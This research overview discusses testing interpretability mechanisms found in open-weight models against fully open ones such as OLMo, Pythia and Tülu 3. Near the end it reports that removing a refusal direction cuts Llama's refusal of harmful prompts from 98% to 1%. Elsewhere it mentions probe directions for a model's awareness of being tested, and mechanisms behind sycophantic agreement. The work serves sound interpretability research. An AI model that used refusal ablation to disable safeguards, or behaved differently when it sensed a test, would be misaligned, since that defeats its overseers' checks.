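# Testing interpretability findings from open-weight models on fully open models

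## Open weights and fully open models

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it learns. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from the computation it carries out. They need access to the weights, so those outside the large companies have mostly studied models that anyone can download, above all Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. They have found many mechanisms in these models, meaning internal structures or computations that contribute causally to some behaviour. A small group of unusually open models makes it possible to check whether the same mechanisms exist in models that other people built from other data.

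*From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, sorts language models into proprietary, open-weight and truly open-source, and classes Llama 3, Gemma 3 and DeepSeek R1 as open-weight. The final weights of these open-weight, or weight-only, models are public, but their training data and full training method are not. A fully open model is released with its weights, training data, code or recipe, and intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of the weights from earlier in training. The recipe is everything that went into making the model, including its architecture, data, data order, training stages and settings. Final weights are enough for a lot of interpretability work, but *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues, 2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), argues that they are too little for many kinds of research.

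### What a researcher can do with weights alone

Suppose a model reads the statement "Madrid is in France" and has to answer whether it is true. It splits the prompt into tokens, and at each token position it carries a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In OLMo 2 7B this vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers. Leaving normalization aside, one layer does the following to the vector $x$ at a position:

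$$h = x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x_{\text{next}} = h + \text{MLP}(h)$$

Attention brings in information from earlier positions. The MLP, a small feed-forward network, processes each position separately. The model produces its answer from the vector at the last position after the last layer, so anything it has computed about Madrid has to reach that position to affect the answer.

A researcher can record the last-position vector at a middle layer for a few hundred true statements and as many false ones, then average each group and subtract one average from the other. The difference is a direction, a vector in activation space associated with a concept, in this case truth.

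A probe is a simple classifier, often a logistic regression, that the researcher fits to the recorded vectors and tests on new statements. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) did this for statements with and without negation, in base models and their post-trained versions. The probes separated true from false statements perfectly or almost perfectly in every model, but several base models did not use that information when they answered. A high probe score therefore shows that the information is present, but not whether the model uses it.

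Some of what a probe picks up may not come from training. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, disturbed the residual stream at one of nine sentences and fitted a probe to identify which one. In OLMo 3 32B before pretraining, with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, against 11.3% with shuffled labels, so the architecture alone carried a good part of the signal.

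Steering goes further, because it changes the computation and watches the output. The researcher adds the direction to the residual stream while the model runs:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\, r\, \hat{v}$$

Here $\hat{v}$ is the direction scaled to length one, $r$ is the typical length of the residual vector at that layer, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. Rubin and colleagues use this scaling, so $\alpha = 4$ means adding a vector four times as long as a typical residual vector. If adding the truth direction changes the model's answer on "Madrid is in France" from false to true, the answer depends on that direction or on something that overlaps with it.

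Patching uses a real activation in place of a constructed one. For example, a researcher can run the model on "Madrid is in Spain", copy the residual vector at one layer and position, and paste it into the run on "Madrid is in France". If the answer flips, the pasted vector carried information that the answer depended on. Repeating this over layers and positions shows where the relevant information is. The two runs can also come from two versions of a model. Laubrock patched between base and post-trained versions and found that, from the middle layers onward, the improvement on negated statements was located at the positions after the statement. Post-training had mostly changed how the model reads out the truth value. In earlier layers, the representation of the statement itself also contributed, strongly in one of the four models compared.

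### What the weights leave out

All of these measurements can be made on Llama, Gemma or Qwen. Even if they all succeeded and showed that a truth direction in Llama 3.1 drives its answers, researchers could not tell from the weights whether that direction came from encyclopedias, from maths solutions marked right or wrong, or from later training on example conversations.

Meta has disclosed only limited information about how it trained Llama 3. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta's Llama Team (2024) announced pretrained and post-trained versions of its largest model, which allows one coarse comparison of the model before and after post-training. Microsoft's entry for *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* describes the training data only as "a new mix of publicly available online data". The paper divides the 15 trillion tokens into roughly 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and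 8% multilingual text. The programmer Simon Willison called this note "somewhat opaque". A researcher cannot search the data for a sentence, count how often a fact occurs in it, or retrain the model without part of it.

Llama is a typical case. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Training data and training compute were among the most opaque areas. Developers of downloadable models scored higher as a group than developers of closed ones, according to Stanford CRFM, the research centre behind the index. However, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all scored in the bottom half.

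### The stages of training

A chat model goes through several stages of training, and a mechanism can arise, grow or disappear in any of them.

Pretraining comes first and takes nearly all the compute. The model learns to predict the next token over trillions of tokens, mostly from the web. For OLMo 2, this stage used at least 90% of the training compute and a mix of about 3.9 trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion for OLMo 2's successor.

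Mid-training keeps the pretraining objective but uses a smaller, curated data mixture with many task examples. In OLMo 2 it took 5–10% of the compute, while the learning rate (which scales each weight update) fell to zero. In OLMo 3 it ran for 100 billion tokens, followed by another 50 or 100 billion tokens of training to handle long documents. Ai2 deliberately included instructions and written-out reasoning in the OLMo 3 mid-training mix. A "base" model may therefore have already seen a good deal of material that looks like chat training data, so finding a mechanism in it does not show that the mechanism came from plain web text.

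Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. *Tülu 3* (2024), by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, describes a public version of this process, applied to Llama 3.1. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers, here to about 939,000 prompts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it to favour the preferred of two answers to the same prompt, using 354,192 preference examples that remained after careful selection. Finally, in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer, for instance to a maths problem, and the model receives a fixed reward only if the answer passes.

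A training stage can improve a model on some tests and make it worse on others. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the 8B Tülu 3 model scored 76.2 after SFT, 84.3 after DPO and 87.6 after RLVR. Its average on six safety tests fell over the same stages, from 93.1 to 87.2 to 85.5. Someone with only the final weights could measure only the final scores, and couldn't tell that most of the loss in safety came with DPO.

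Training recipes also differ in the order of their stages. OLMo 3 follows Tülu 3 in placing DPO before RLVR. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026), the report on a Swiss fully open family, puts RLVR before DPO and, for the 8B model, adds a last stage that trains on a published charter of values. A "DPO checkpoint" from Apertus has therefore already been through reinforcement learning, unlike one from OLMo 3, so it would be misleading to treat the two as equivalent because they share a name.

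### What a fully open release adds

Checkpoints let researchers find when a mechanism appears during training. In the experiment on disturbed sentences, Rubin and colleagues also asked OLMo 3 32B which sentence they had altered. After 8.4 billion training tokens, the probe reached 98.3% accuracy, while the model's own answers were at chance, 11.1%. For the released base model, the figures were 99.1% and 89.6%. A weight-only release would have provided only the second pair of figures, hiding the long stretch of training in which the probe could easily read the information but the model could not report it.

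Public training data lets researchers check what a model had read by a given point in training. For *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained a suite of models on the same public text in the same order and released a script that reconstructs every batch. Using these models, they found that after 65,000 steps, or 45% of training, models with at least 2.8 billion parameters began to do better on questions whose key terms were frequent in the data. This correlation was absent at earlier checkpoints and largely absent in smaller models.

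Researchers who have both the data and the code can also rerun part of the training. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% and the last 21% of training from earlier checkpoints, with most pronouns changed to feminine ones, and this reduced gender bias on the benchmark they had targeted. Such an experiment gives much stronger evidence about a cause than a correlation with word counts does. Each one requires a partial training run, which is why these experiments tend to use small models.

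A seed sets the random starting point of a training run, and runs that differ only in seed show how much variation chance produces. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) adds nine training runs at each of five Pythia sizes, with different initial weights and batch compositions. At the end of training, runs of the same size agreed only moderately on individual test answers (a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Two of the runs at 410 million parameters were outliers with sudden spikes in training loss. Someone who studied only one of those two could have mistaken its oddities for effects of the training recipe.

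### The main fully open families

SmolLM, from Hugging Face, belongs with the families above. Walsh and colleagues count it as fully open because its weights, data and code are open and its recipes are documented. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), SmolLM's third version was trained on 11.2 trillion tokens in three stages.

| Family | Data and code | Checkpoints and stages | Source |
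|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 70M to 12B | The Pile, with and without near-duplicates; training code; batch-by-batch reconstruction | 154 per model, from step 0; base models only | Biderman and colleagues |
| PolyPythias, 14M to 410M | The Pile, tokenized and pre-shuffled for each seed | Nine extra seeds at five sizes, about 7,000 new checkpoints; base models only | van der Wal and colleagues |
| OLMo 2, 7B, 13B and 32B | Pretraining, mid-training, SFT, DPO and RLVR data; code and training logs | Thousands of checkpoints; Base and Instruct | Walsh and colleagues |
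| OLMo 3 and 3.1, 7B and 32B | The exact training mixes and the larger pools behind them; post-training data, code and logs | Intermediate checkpoints and the end of each stage; Base, Think and Instruct (each via SFT, DPO and RLVR), RL-Zero at 7B | Ettinger and colleagues |
| Apertus 1.5, 8B and 70B | List of exact dataset versions; SFT mix and preference pairs; training code | Base, SFT, RL and final models, a separate DPO model at 8B; major intermediate checkpoints | Xu and colleagues |
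| SmolLM | Weights, data, code and recipes | Three pretraining stages in SmolLM3 | Walsh and colleagues; *Agentic Large Language Models* |

OLMo 3 offers the most branches. Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and Instruct models answer directly. RL-Zero skips SFT and DPO and applies RLVR to the base model, in separate runs for mathematics, code, instruction following and a general mix. A researcher who finds something in Think can look for it in RL-Zero to learn whether reinforcement learning alone can produce it.

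Some releases lack checkpoints from early in training, which a table may not show. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026), a study of ten OLMo 2 7B checkpoints, had to start at 1 billion tokens because no earlier checkpoint was available. In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues found that Pythia models begin to learn word endings before about 100 million tokens, but they could not check for this in OLMo 3, which has no checkpoints near that point. The Pythia models are old and weak, but they are still the better choice for studying the earliest stage of training. However, *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) left out Pythia 2.8B because its checkpoints may not match the published order of the data.

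A final base model can be the product of more than one training run. For OLMo 2 7B, Ai2 ran mid-training three times with the data in different orders and averaged the resulting weights, so the released base model is not a checkpoint from any of those runs. Apertus 1.5 continues the training of Apertus 1.0 with 4 trillion more tokens for the 8B model and 2 trillion for the 70B, including images and audio, so a mechanism in its base model may have formed during the training of either version.

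There have been few new fully open releases. In March 2026 Ai2 released Olmo Hybrid, a fully open 7B family that combines attention with recurrent layers, so it is well suited to testing whether a mechanism needs a pure attention architecture. Ai2's October release, Olmo-core 3, is training code, and Ai2 announced no new Olmo language model between August and November. Apertus 1.5 came out on 24 July 2026, according to CSCS, the Swiss supercomputing centre where it was trained. Swissinfo reports that version 2.0 should follow in 2027.

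### Tülu 3, the half-open case

Tülu 3 is only partly open by the definition used here, because every Tülu 3 model starts from Llama 3.1 base weights, whose pretraining data is undisclosed. Lambert and colleagues call it fully open, which is accurate for post-training. They released the SFT, preference and RLVR data, the code, and a checkpoint after every stage, at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters.

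How much this limits researchers depends on where the mechanism first appears. If the truth direction is absent from the Llama base model but present after SFT, the relevant training data is public, and researchers can remove part of it and repeat that stage. If the direction is already in the base model, they can't trace it further because Llama's pretraining data isn't public.

Tülu 3 can help separate the effects of the base model from those of post-training. It has the same base model as Llama 3.1 Instruct, which Meta post-trained with its own recipe, so a difference between the two points to post-training. OLMo 2 Instruct has a different base model and a post-training recipe that Ai2 adapted from Tülu 3, so a difference between it and Tülu 3 points mainly to the base model. The second comparison is less controlled because Ai2 changed some of the data and extended the RLVR stage. The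 public data also depends partly on closed models, since GPT-4o wrote many of the maths problems and their solutions.

### General or specific to one recipe

A mechanism found in a weight-only model may be common to language models in general, or it may be recipe-specific, present only in models made with a particular recipe or some part of it. There is reason to expect that some regularities are general. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) reports such a regularity, drawing on Pythia and on GPT-2 models trained on a different corpus. However, this regularity is in behaviour, and two networks can behave alike for different internal reasons.

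Evidence about mechanisms often covers a narrower range of models than it appears to. Van der Wal and colleagues cite work in which several kinds of circuit appeared in Pythia models between 2 and 10 billion tokens of training, regardless of model size. One was the induction head, an attention component that continues a pattern from earlier in the text. But the original Pythia models share an architecture, a corpus and a data order, so their agreement is evidence about only one training recipe.

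Llama and OLMo differ in many ways at once, including their training data, tokenizer, the length of each training stage, and, in OLMo 2, where normalization happens in each layer. A mechanism found in both models is therefore unlikely to depend on any one of these differences. If a mechanism found in Llama is missing from OLMo, any of them could be the cause, and researchers can test them only by changing OLMo's training. They can add a suspected ingredient and see whether the mechanism appears, but nobody outside Meta can remove the same ingredient from Llama's pretraining. Even a complete causal explanation of the mechanism in OLMo applies to Llama only on the assumption that both models acquired it in the same way.

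## Stating the claim and choosing the second model

Researchers often report a mechanism by its location, such as "head 5 in layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B does X." To test the finding on OLMo 2, they first have to restate it as a claim that could be true or false of a model with different weights.

### Why an address does not carry over

An attention layer consists of several heads that work side by side. Each head $h$ has its own attention weights $A_h$, which fix how much each position takes from each earlier one. It also has its own matrices $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$, which fix what it reads there and what it writes into the residual stream. The layer adds up the results:

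$$\text{Attention}(x) = \sum_h A_h\, x\, W_V^h W_O^h$$

An attention layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the order of the heads makes no difference. If someone swapped all the weights of heads 5 and 9 in a layer, the model would produce exactly the same outputs, but "head 5 does X" would now be false.

The cognitive scientist Sean Trott gives an example in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited* using Pythia 14M, which has six layers of four heads. Suppose a researcher finds two heads that track which adjectives belong to which noun, and reports them as heads 1 and 2 of layer 4. If somebody retrained the model with another random seed, there would be no reason to expect these heads to have the same numbers. The layer number is less arbitrary, because layers run in order and layer 4 can only work with the output of layers 1 to 3.

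Directions have the same problem. Truth directions from Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B both have 4,096 entries, but comparing them entry by entry is meaningless because each model learned its own axes during training.

A testable version of the claim has to specify the inputs, the measure and its cut-off, the effect of an intervention, and the models it covers. Suppose the finding is that head 5 in layer 12 copies whatever followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. A testable version could be: "In language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters trained mainly on English, at least one head puts over half its attention on the token after the earlier occurrence when the input is a random sequence repeated twice. Switching off all such heads hurts predictions on the second copy more than switching off the same number of random heads from the same layers." A test on OLMo 2 could show this claim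 to be false. The one-half cut-off is arbitrary, so the researcher should fix it before testing the second model.

When stating a claim, researchers most easily forget to say which models it covers. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) describes a model instance as $m_{A,\theta,D}$, with architecture $A$, starting parameters $\theta$ and training data $D$. Trott points out that the field has not agreed on what a representative sample of such instances would be. For a chat model, $D$ must also include the post-training data.

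### Five kinds of correspondence

Even when the claim is clear, two mechanisms can match in some respects and not in others. Trott proposes five ways in which mechanisms in different models may correspond, borrowing from neuroscience, where researchers compare cell types by function, connections and development even though no two brains are alike.

Induction heads are the best-studied example. When "Mrs" appears again in a text that has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head raises the probability that "Dalloway" comes next. This takes two heads in different layers. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies some information about each token into the next position, so the position of "Dalloway" also holds information about "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head in the later layer attends to the position whose copied information matches the current token, and copies the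 token from there.

| Correspondence | What has to match | Induction heads | What the test requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functional | The components meet the same definition, and removing them changes behaviour in a similar way | Heads that fit the definition occur in models of many sizes | Weights of both models |
| Developmental | The mechanism appears at a similar point in training | Their growth follows a similar course in different models | Checkpoints of both models |
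| Positional | It sits in the same layer, or at the same fraction of the model's depth | They tend to sit at similar relative depths | Weights |
| Relational | It connects to other components in the same way | By definition they depend on a previous-token head | Weights, and interventions on both components |
| Configurational | It occupies a corresponding region or shape in weight or activation space | Trott knows of no study | Weights, and some way of aligning two spaces |

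Trott regards functional correspondence as the only kind strictly necessary for calling two mechanisms the same. The last column of the table affects the choice of models, because a claim about development needs two fully open ones. Meta released no pretraining checkpoints for Llama, so nobody can compare when a mechanism arose in Llama with when it arose in OLMo.

Induction heads work on sequences of tokens, as language models do, and remembering earlier sequences helps to predict the next token. Trott expects mechanisms of this kind to recur across models more reliably than ones that researchers define from the start by an abstract human concept. That seems reasonable, though it rests mainly on the success of induction heads.

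### Previous-token heads in 36 training runs

To try out the scheme, Trott chose about the simplest mechanism available, a head that attends to the token immediately before the current one. For a sentence of $n$ tokens, let $A_h(i,j)$ be the attention that head $h$ directs from token $i$ to token $j$. The head's score is

$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1)$$

The sum starts at the second token because the first has no predecessor. The attention from each token adds up to 1, so $R_h$ is the average share that goes to the previous token. A head that puts all its attention on the previous token scores 1. A head that spreads its attention evenly over the current and all earlier tokens would score about 0.14 on a sentence of 20 tokens.

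Trott ran sentences from ten English stories through Pythia models of 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters, with nine seeds of each size. Each of the 36 runs contributed 16 checkpoints, most of them from the first 1,000 steps.

Trott tracked the highest score of any head in each run. In all four model sizes, this score began to climb at around 1,000 steps, or roughly 2 billion tokens. A smooth function of the logarithm of the training step alone explained 95% of the variance across all runs. The score's trajectories had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes.

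These figures are a little less impressive than they look, since any two quantities that start low, rise once and stay high will correlate strongly if they rise at roughly similar times. The timing of the onset is stronger evidence, because the fitted curve places it in a narrow window, between steps 512 and 2,000 of a 143,000-step run.

Agreement on position was weaker. In the 14M model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 or layer 4, depending on the seed. Across sizes, they tended somewhat toward the middle layers, but with little consistency overall. A claim that named layer 3 would therefore have failed in some retrained copies of the same model, so finding a Llama mechanism in a different layer of OLMo is not a failed replication. The researcher should search every layer and report relative depth.

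The larger models started earlier, rose more steeply and reached higher peaks. Part of the difference in peaks may come from the measure, because larger models have more heads and the highest of many scores tends to be higher than the highest of a few.

Trott's study also leaves open whether the timing depends on training steps or tokens. Every Pythia model processes about 2 million tokens per step, so 1,000 steps always correspond to about 2 billion tokens. OLMo 2 7B processes 1,024 sequences of 4,096 tokens per step, or about 4.2 million tokens, according to the settings that Walsh and colleagues list. Previous-token heads should therefore appear in OLMo 2 before step 500 if they need 2 billion tokens, but after about 4.2 billion tokens if they need 1,000 weight updates. A developmental claim has to specify steps or tokens to give a definite prediction for OLMo 2.

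Trott measured only where the heads attend, and did not remove any to see what they contribute. The study therefore shows that an attention pattern develops similarly across the models, but whether the heads also serve the same function remains to be tested.

### Trott's replies to objections

Some researchers may want to understand only one model, perhaps because millions of people use it. Trott accepts that their findings don't need to generalize, but observes that most researchers in the field hope for findings that hold across models. If no findings carried over, researchers would have to start again with every important release.

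Another objection is that automated tools may soon find the circuits in each new model, so nobody will need to extrapolate. Trott replies that even with many findings about individual models, researchers would still need a vocabulary for their similarities and differences. More practically, somebody must write the functional definition of the target before an automated search can look for it.

Trott deliberately chose a simple case study, one elementary kind of head in one family of models, as a lower bound. If findings did not carry over between seeds of a single architecture, there would be little hope for anything more ambitious. That reasoning is fair, but agreement among Pythia runs is evidence about only one training recipe.

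Trott treats the four kinds of correspondence other than functional correspondence as optional, but values the extra information they provide. If two circuits do the same job but emerge at different times, the difference in timing may be traceable to some difference between the models. The other kinds can also raise confidence that two circuits are alike, because different systems often do the same job in different ways.

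Finally, most developers release neither seeds nor checkpoints. Trott responds that a question can be hard to study and still matter, and that not every study needs every kind of correspondence. Researchers can compare position and relations using only the final weights. Trott also concedes the deeper problem that the available models are not a representative sample of possible models, because commercial and research interests determined which ones exist. Adding more models from the same few developers doesn't make the sample representative.

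### Size, architecture and tokenizer

The ideal second model would differ from the first only in the thing under study. No such model exists for Llama, so researchers have to decide which other differences to accept.

Size is the easiest property to match. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues list OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 3 7B with the same number of layers, the same residual stream width and 32 heads per layer. Llama 3.1 8B has the same dimensions, so layer 12 is at the same relative depth in all three models. Models of the same size can still differ in training. Pythia 6.9B was trained on about 300 billion tokens, less than a tenth as many as OLMo 2 7B, so a mechanism may be missing from it only because it had too little training.

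The inside of a layer is harder to match. Llama, like Pythia and GPT-2, normalizes the input to each attention block, while OLMo 2 normalizes the output:

$$\text{Llama, Pythia:}\quad h = x + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(x)) \qquad\qquad \text{OLMo 2:}\quad h = x + \text{Norm}(\text{Attention}(x))$$

OLMo 2 also normalizes the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention weights. Walsh and colleagues made both changes to keep training stable. A mechanism that relies on very large values or very sharp attention could be absent from OLMo 2 solely because of these changes. Adding OLMo 3 as a third model would not help rule out this explanation, because it inherited the same arrangement, but adding Pythia would help if it can do the task.

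To vary the architecture on purpose, a researcher can compare OLMo 3 7B with Ai2's hybrid model, which combines attention and recurrent layers. According to *Olmo Hybrid* (2026), the hybrid's Instruct version was trained on exactly the same Instruct SFT and DPO data as OLMo 3 7B. The match is not perfect, because the hybrid's earlier fine-tuning on reasoning traces included some new traces and its post-training stopped after DPO. The hybrid is therefore best compared with OLMo 3's Instruct-DPO checkpoint, which has not gone through reinforcement learning.

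Different tokenizers can spoil a comparison without anyone noticing. Patching experiments usually need pairs of prompts that line up token by token. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, for example, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) patched between statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France" and "The city of Paris is in France", and chose statements whose lengths and positions matched. A city name that is one token in Llama may be two in OLMo, so the researcher has to filter the pairs again for the second model and should check that the remaining sets are still comparable. The measure can also depend on the tokenizer, as the line-break example below shows.

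### Training stage

A mechanism found in Llama 3.1 Instruct needs to be tested on a fully open model that has also been post-trained. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compares probe directions for evaluation awareness, meaning a model's recognition that it is in a test, across OLMo's training stages. The directions from the SFT, DPO and Think checkpoints were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). The base model's direction had a similarity to them of only 0.72 at 7B and 0.83 at 32B. Someone who compared Llama Instruct with an OLMo base model could easily mistake a difference between training stages for a difference between training recipes. The choice among post-trained checkpoints would hardly matter, at least for this property.

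If the question is whether post-training created the mechanism, the comparison has to include a base model, and its prompts will need rewriting. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) reports that the base version of Qwen3 1.7B produced gibberish when given chat-formatted prompts, so plain prompts were used for the base model only. On introspective questions, the word "philosophy" then appeared in under 9% of the base model's answers and in 34% of the chat model's. The paper acknowledges that this contrast mixes the effect of post-training with the effect of the prompt format.

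*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) describes a better procedure. The researchers had first traced how a user's stated opinion pulls instruction-tuned models toward a wrong answer, using prompts that contained the sentence "I believe the answer is" followed by an option. In a base model, nothing establishes that "I" is a user and "you" the model, so they wrote a version without pronouns for Llama 3.1 8B base. They then reran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with the new wording inside the chat format, so that the two models saw the same wording, though not the same format. They compared heads only on questions that were usable for both checkpoints. The mechanism was already present in the base model. Post-training had barely changed the heads that retrieve the answer and had strengthened those that carry the opinion.

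Fully open models let researchers choose more precisely which training stage to study. In addition to Gemma and Qwen, Laubrock included OLMo 2, OLMo 3 and Apertus, partly because their developers had released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, so Laubrock could follow a change between the base and final models step by step.

### A model that fails the task cannot test the mechanism

Before measuring anything inside the second model, a researcher should check that it can do the task. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that a language model tracks how many characters it has produced since the last line break, which helps it break lines at a consistent width. In the T-Tech study *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, Sinii and Balagansky (2026) looked for the same character counting in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen.

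Sinii and Balagansky took 1,000 web documents without line breaks, wrapped each at 150 characters, and checked whether the models predicted a break where one belonged. Some tokenizers treat a line break as a separate token, and others merge it with spaces or other characters, so for every model they counted any token containing a line break as a break. They then fitted a linear probe at each layer to predict the number of characters since the last break. The $R^2$ in the table is the share of variance in that number that the best probe could predict.

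| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Best probe $R^2$ | Best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7%, depending on size | 0.363 | 6 |
| Pythia 160M | 36.1% | 0.744 | 3 |
| Pythia 410M | 63.8% | 0.724 | 6 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | 0.852 | 5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.9% | 0.868 | 11 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 63.9–75.1% across the Gemma 3 family | 0.491 | 18 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no figure | 0.791 | 5 |

GPT-2 can barely wrap text at any size, so its weak probe result is expected and isn't evidence about how models that learned the task do it. If a researcher removed the position signal from GPT-2 and accuracy stayed at 15%, that would not count against the claim that models use the signal to place line breaks, because GPT-2 was barely placing them to begin with. Someone who used GPT-2 as the only second model might have concluded that the mechanism was specific to Anthropic's model.

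Pythia 160M is harder to interpret. The probe reads position from it slightly better than from Pythia 410M, but the model's accuracy is much lower. Either the smaller model has the count and uses it poorly, or the probe is picking up something that correlates with the count. Conversely, Gemma 3 4B has a modest probe score, although its family predicts line breaks well. Sinii and Balagansky call the probes correlational. Their results show that position can be read from most of these models, but only an intervention could show that the models depend on it.

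The gap between GPT-2 and Pythia has no settled explanation. Size doesn't explain it, because GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, scores 44 points lower than Pythia 410M. Sinii and Balagansky think the training data and its formatting matter more, which is plausible, but the two families also differ in architecture and tokenizer. Shirin Abkenar and colleagues describe ten GPT-2 models that Stanford's CRFM trained with different seeds on a public corpus. Pythia's corpus is public too, so someone could count how much hard-wrapped text each corpus contains, then fine-tune one of the GPT-2 models on wrapped text to see whether the ability appears.

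The study also shows that only some claims carry over between models. The best layer ranged from 3 to 18, whereas Anthropic had found the peak very early in its model. In the two Pythia models, the best layers were 3 and 6, both a quarter of the way through the network, so the relative position carried over even though the layer number differed.

When the average activations for each character count are plotted in two dimensions, they form a curve that turns steadily as the count grows. The direction of turning is arbitrary, because the plot's axes come from principal component analysis, which leaves the sign of each axis undetermined, and flipping one axis reverses the rotation. T-Tech reports that the curve turns counterclockwise in Llama and Qwen and clockwise in Gemma 2 and GPT-2, but this is not evidence of a difference between the models, as T-Tech takes it to be. The curve's period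 is about 155 in all three of the stronger models. This could be a real agreement or could reflect the line width of 150, and repeating the test at a width of 80 would show which.

OLMo was not among the models, so the only evidence for this mechanism from fully open models comes from Pythia. A researcher who wants to add OLMo should set a minimum accuracy in advance and, if a model falls below it, try a larger one from the same family or put a few worked examples in the prompt. Du and colleagues, who worked with true and false statements, began every prompt with two labeled examples of each, which let them use the same task format for base and post-trained models.

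### Llama 3.1 Instruct, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 Instruct

Testing a mechanism found in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on two other models is often more informative than testing it on one. The two can be Tülu 3 8B, which has the same base model, and OLMo 2 7B Instruct, which has much the same post-training as Tülu 3. Nobody seems to have published a controlled comparison of these three models, so what follows is a design, with results from studies that cover parts of it.

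| Pair | What they share | What differs | What a difference points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct and Tülu 3 | Architecture, tokenizer and all of pretraining | All post-training data and settings, with Meta's data undisclosed | Post-training, but no particular part of it |
| Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 Instruct | The sequence SFT, DPO, RLVR, and an SFT mix that Ai2 adapted from one to the other | Architecture, tokenizer, pretraining and mid-training; also preference data and learning rates | Mostly the base model |
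| Llama 3.1 Instruct and OLMo 2 Instruct | Size and general design | Everything above | Nothing in particular |

Let $M(b, p)$ be the measured strength of the mechanism in a model with base $b$ and post-training $p$. The gap between Llama Instruct and OLMo 2 Instruct then splits into two parts:

$$M(\text{Llama}, \text{Meta}) - M(\text{OLMo}, \text{Tülu}') = \underbrace{M(\text{Llama}, \text{Meta}) - M(\text{Llama}, \text{Tülu})}_{\text{post-training}} + \underbrace{M(\text{Llama}, \text{Tülu}) - M(\text{OLMo}, \text{Tülu}')}_{\text{mostly base model}}$$

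The prime marks Ai2's changes to the Tülu recipe for OLMo 2. Walsh and colleagues replaced some of the models that generate answers for the preference data, because of their licences, and found that OLMo 2 needed considerably higher learning rates. The recipe also requires some of the preference data to be sampled from the model being trained, so the data differs between base models by design. The SFT checkpoints of Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 are therefore the cleanest pair, if the mechanism is present by then. Among the final OLMo 2 models, the 7B is a better match than the 13B, which went through two extra rounds of RLVR.

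Both base models are also available, so a researcher can measure how much Tülu-style post-training changed the mechanism on each base by computing $M(\text{Llama}, \text{Tülu}) - M(\text{Llama}, 0)$ and $M(\text{OLMo}, \text{Tülu}') - M(\text{OLMo}, 0)$, where 0 means no post-training. If the two changes are in the same direction, the post-training probably has a similar effect on both bases, even if the mechanism starts out stronger in one of them. The sizes of the changes are harder to compare. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) deals with a similar problem in two pairs of models from different families. It bases its main claim on the pattern that recurs within both pairs and treats differences in magnitude between families as descriptive only.

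The pairs also allow different tests. Llama Instruct and Tülu 3 were trained from the same base weights, so their activation spaces still largely line up, and a researcher can move a direction from one model to the other. Moving a direction between Tülu 3 and OLMo 2 requires a method for aligning their activation spaces. Without one, the researcher has to find the direction separately in each model and compare its effects.

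Du and colleagues carried out much of the Llama half, using Llama 3.1 8B base, Meta's Instruct model and the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint. They found a very similar truth direction in all three. On statements about cities, the base model's direction steered the Instruct model's true-or-false answers about as well as the Instruct model's own direction did, with effects of 0.90 and 0.88, where 1 is a complete flip. Two different post-training recipes barely changed the direction, which suggests that it comes from Llama's pretraining. The natural next question is whether OLMo 2 has a direction with the same effect.

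The results for refusal of harmful requests were different. Llama Instruct refused 98% of the harmful prompts. Removing its own refusal direction lowered this to 1%, removing the one from Tülu 3 SFT lowered it to 36%, and removing the base model's lowered it only to 95%. Meta's and Ai2's post-training thus produced refusal directions that partly overlap. How much they overlap is hard to judge, because the method worked poorly on the Tülu checkpoint, which still refused 79% of the prompts after its own direction was removed. Llama Instruct had also been through all of post-training, while the Tülu checkpoint had only been through SFT.

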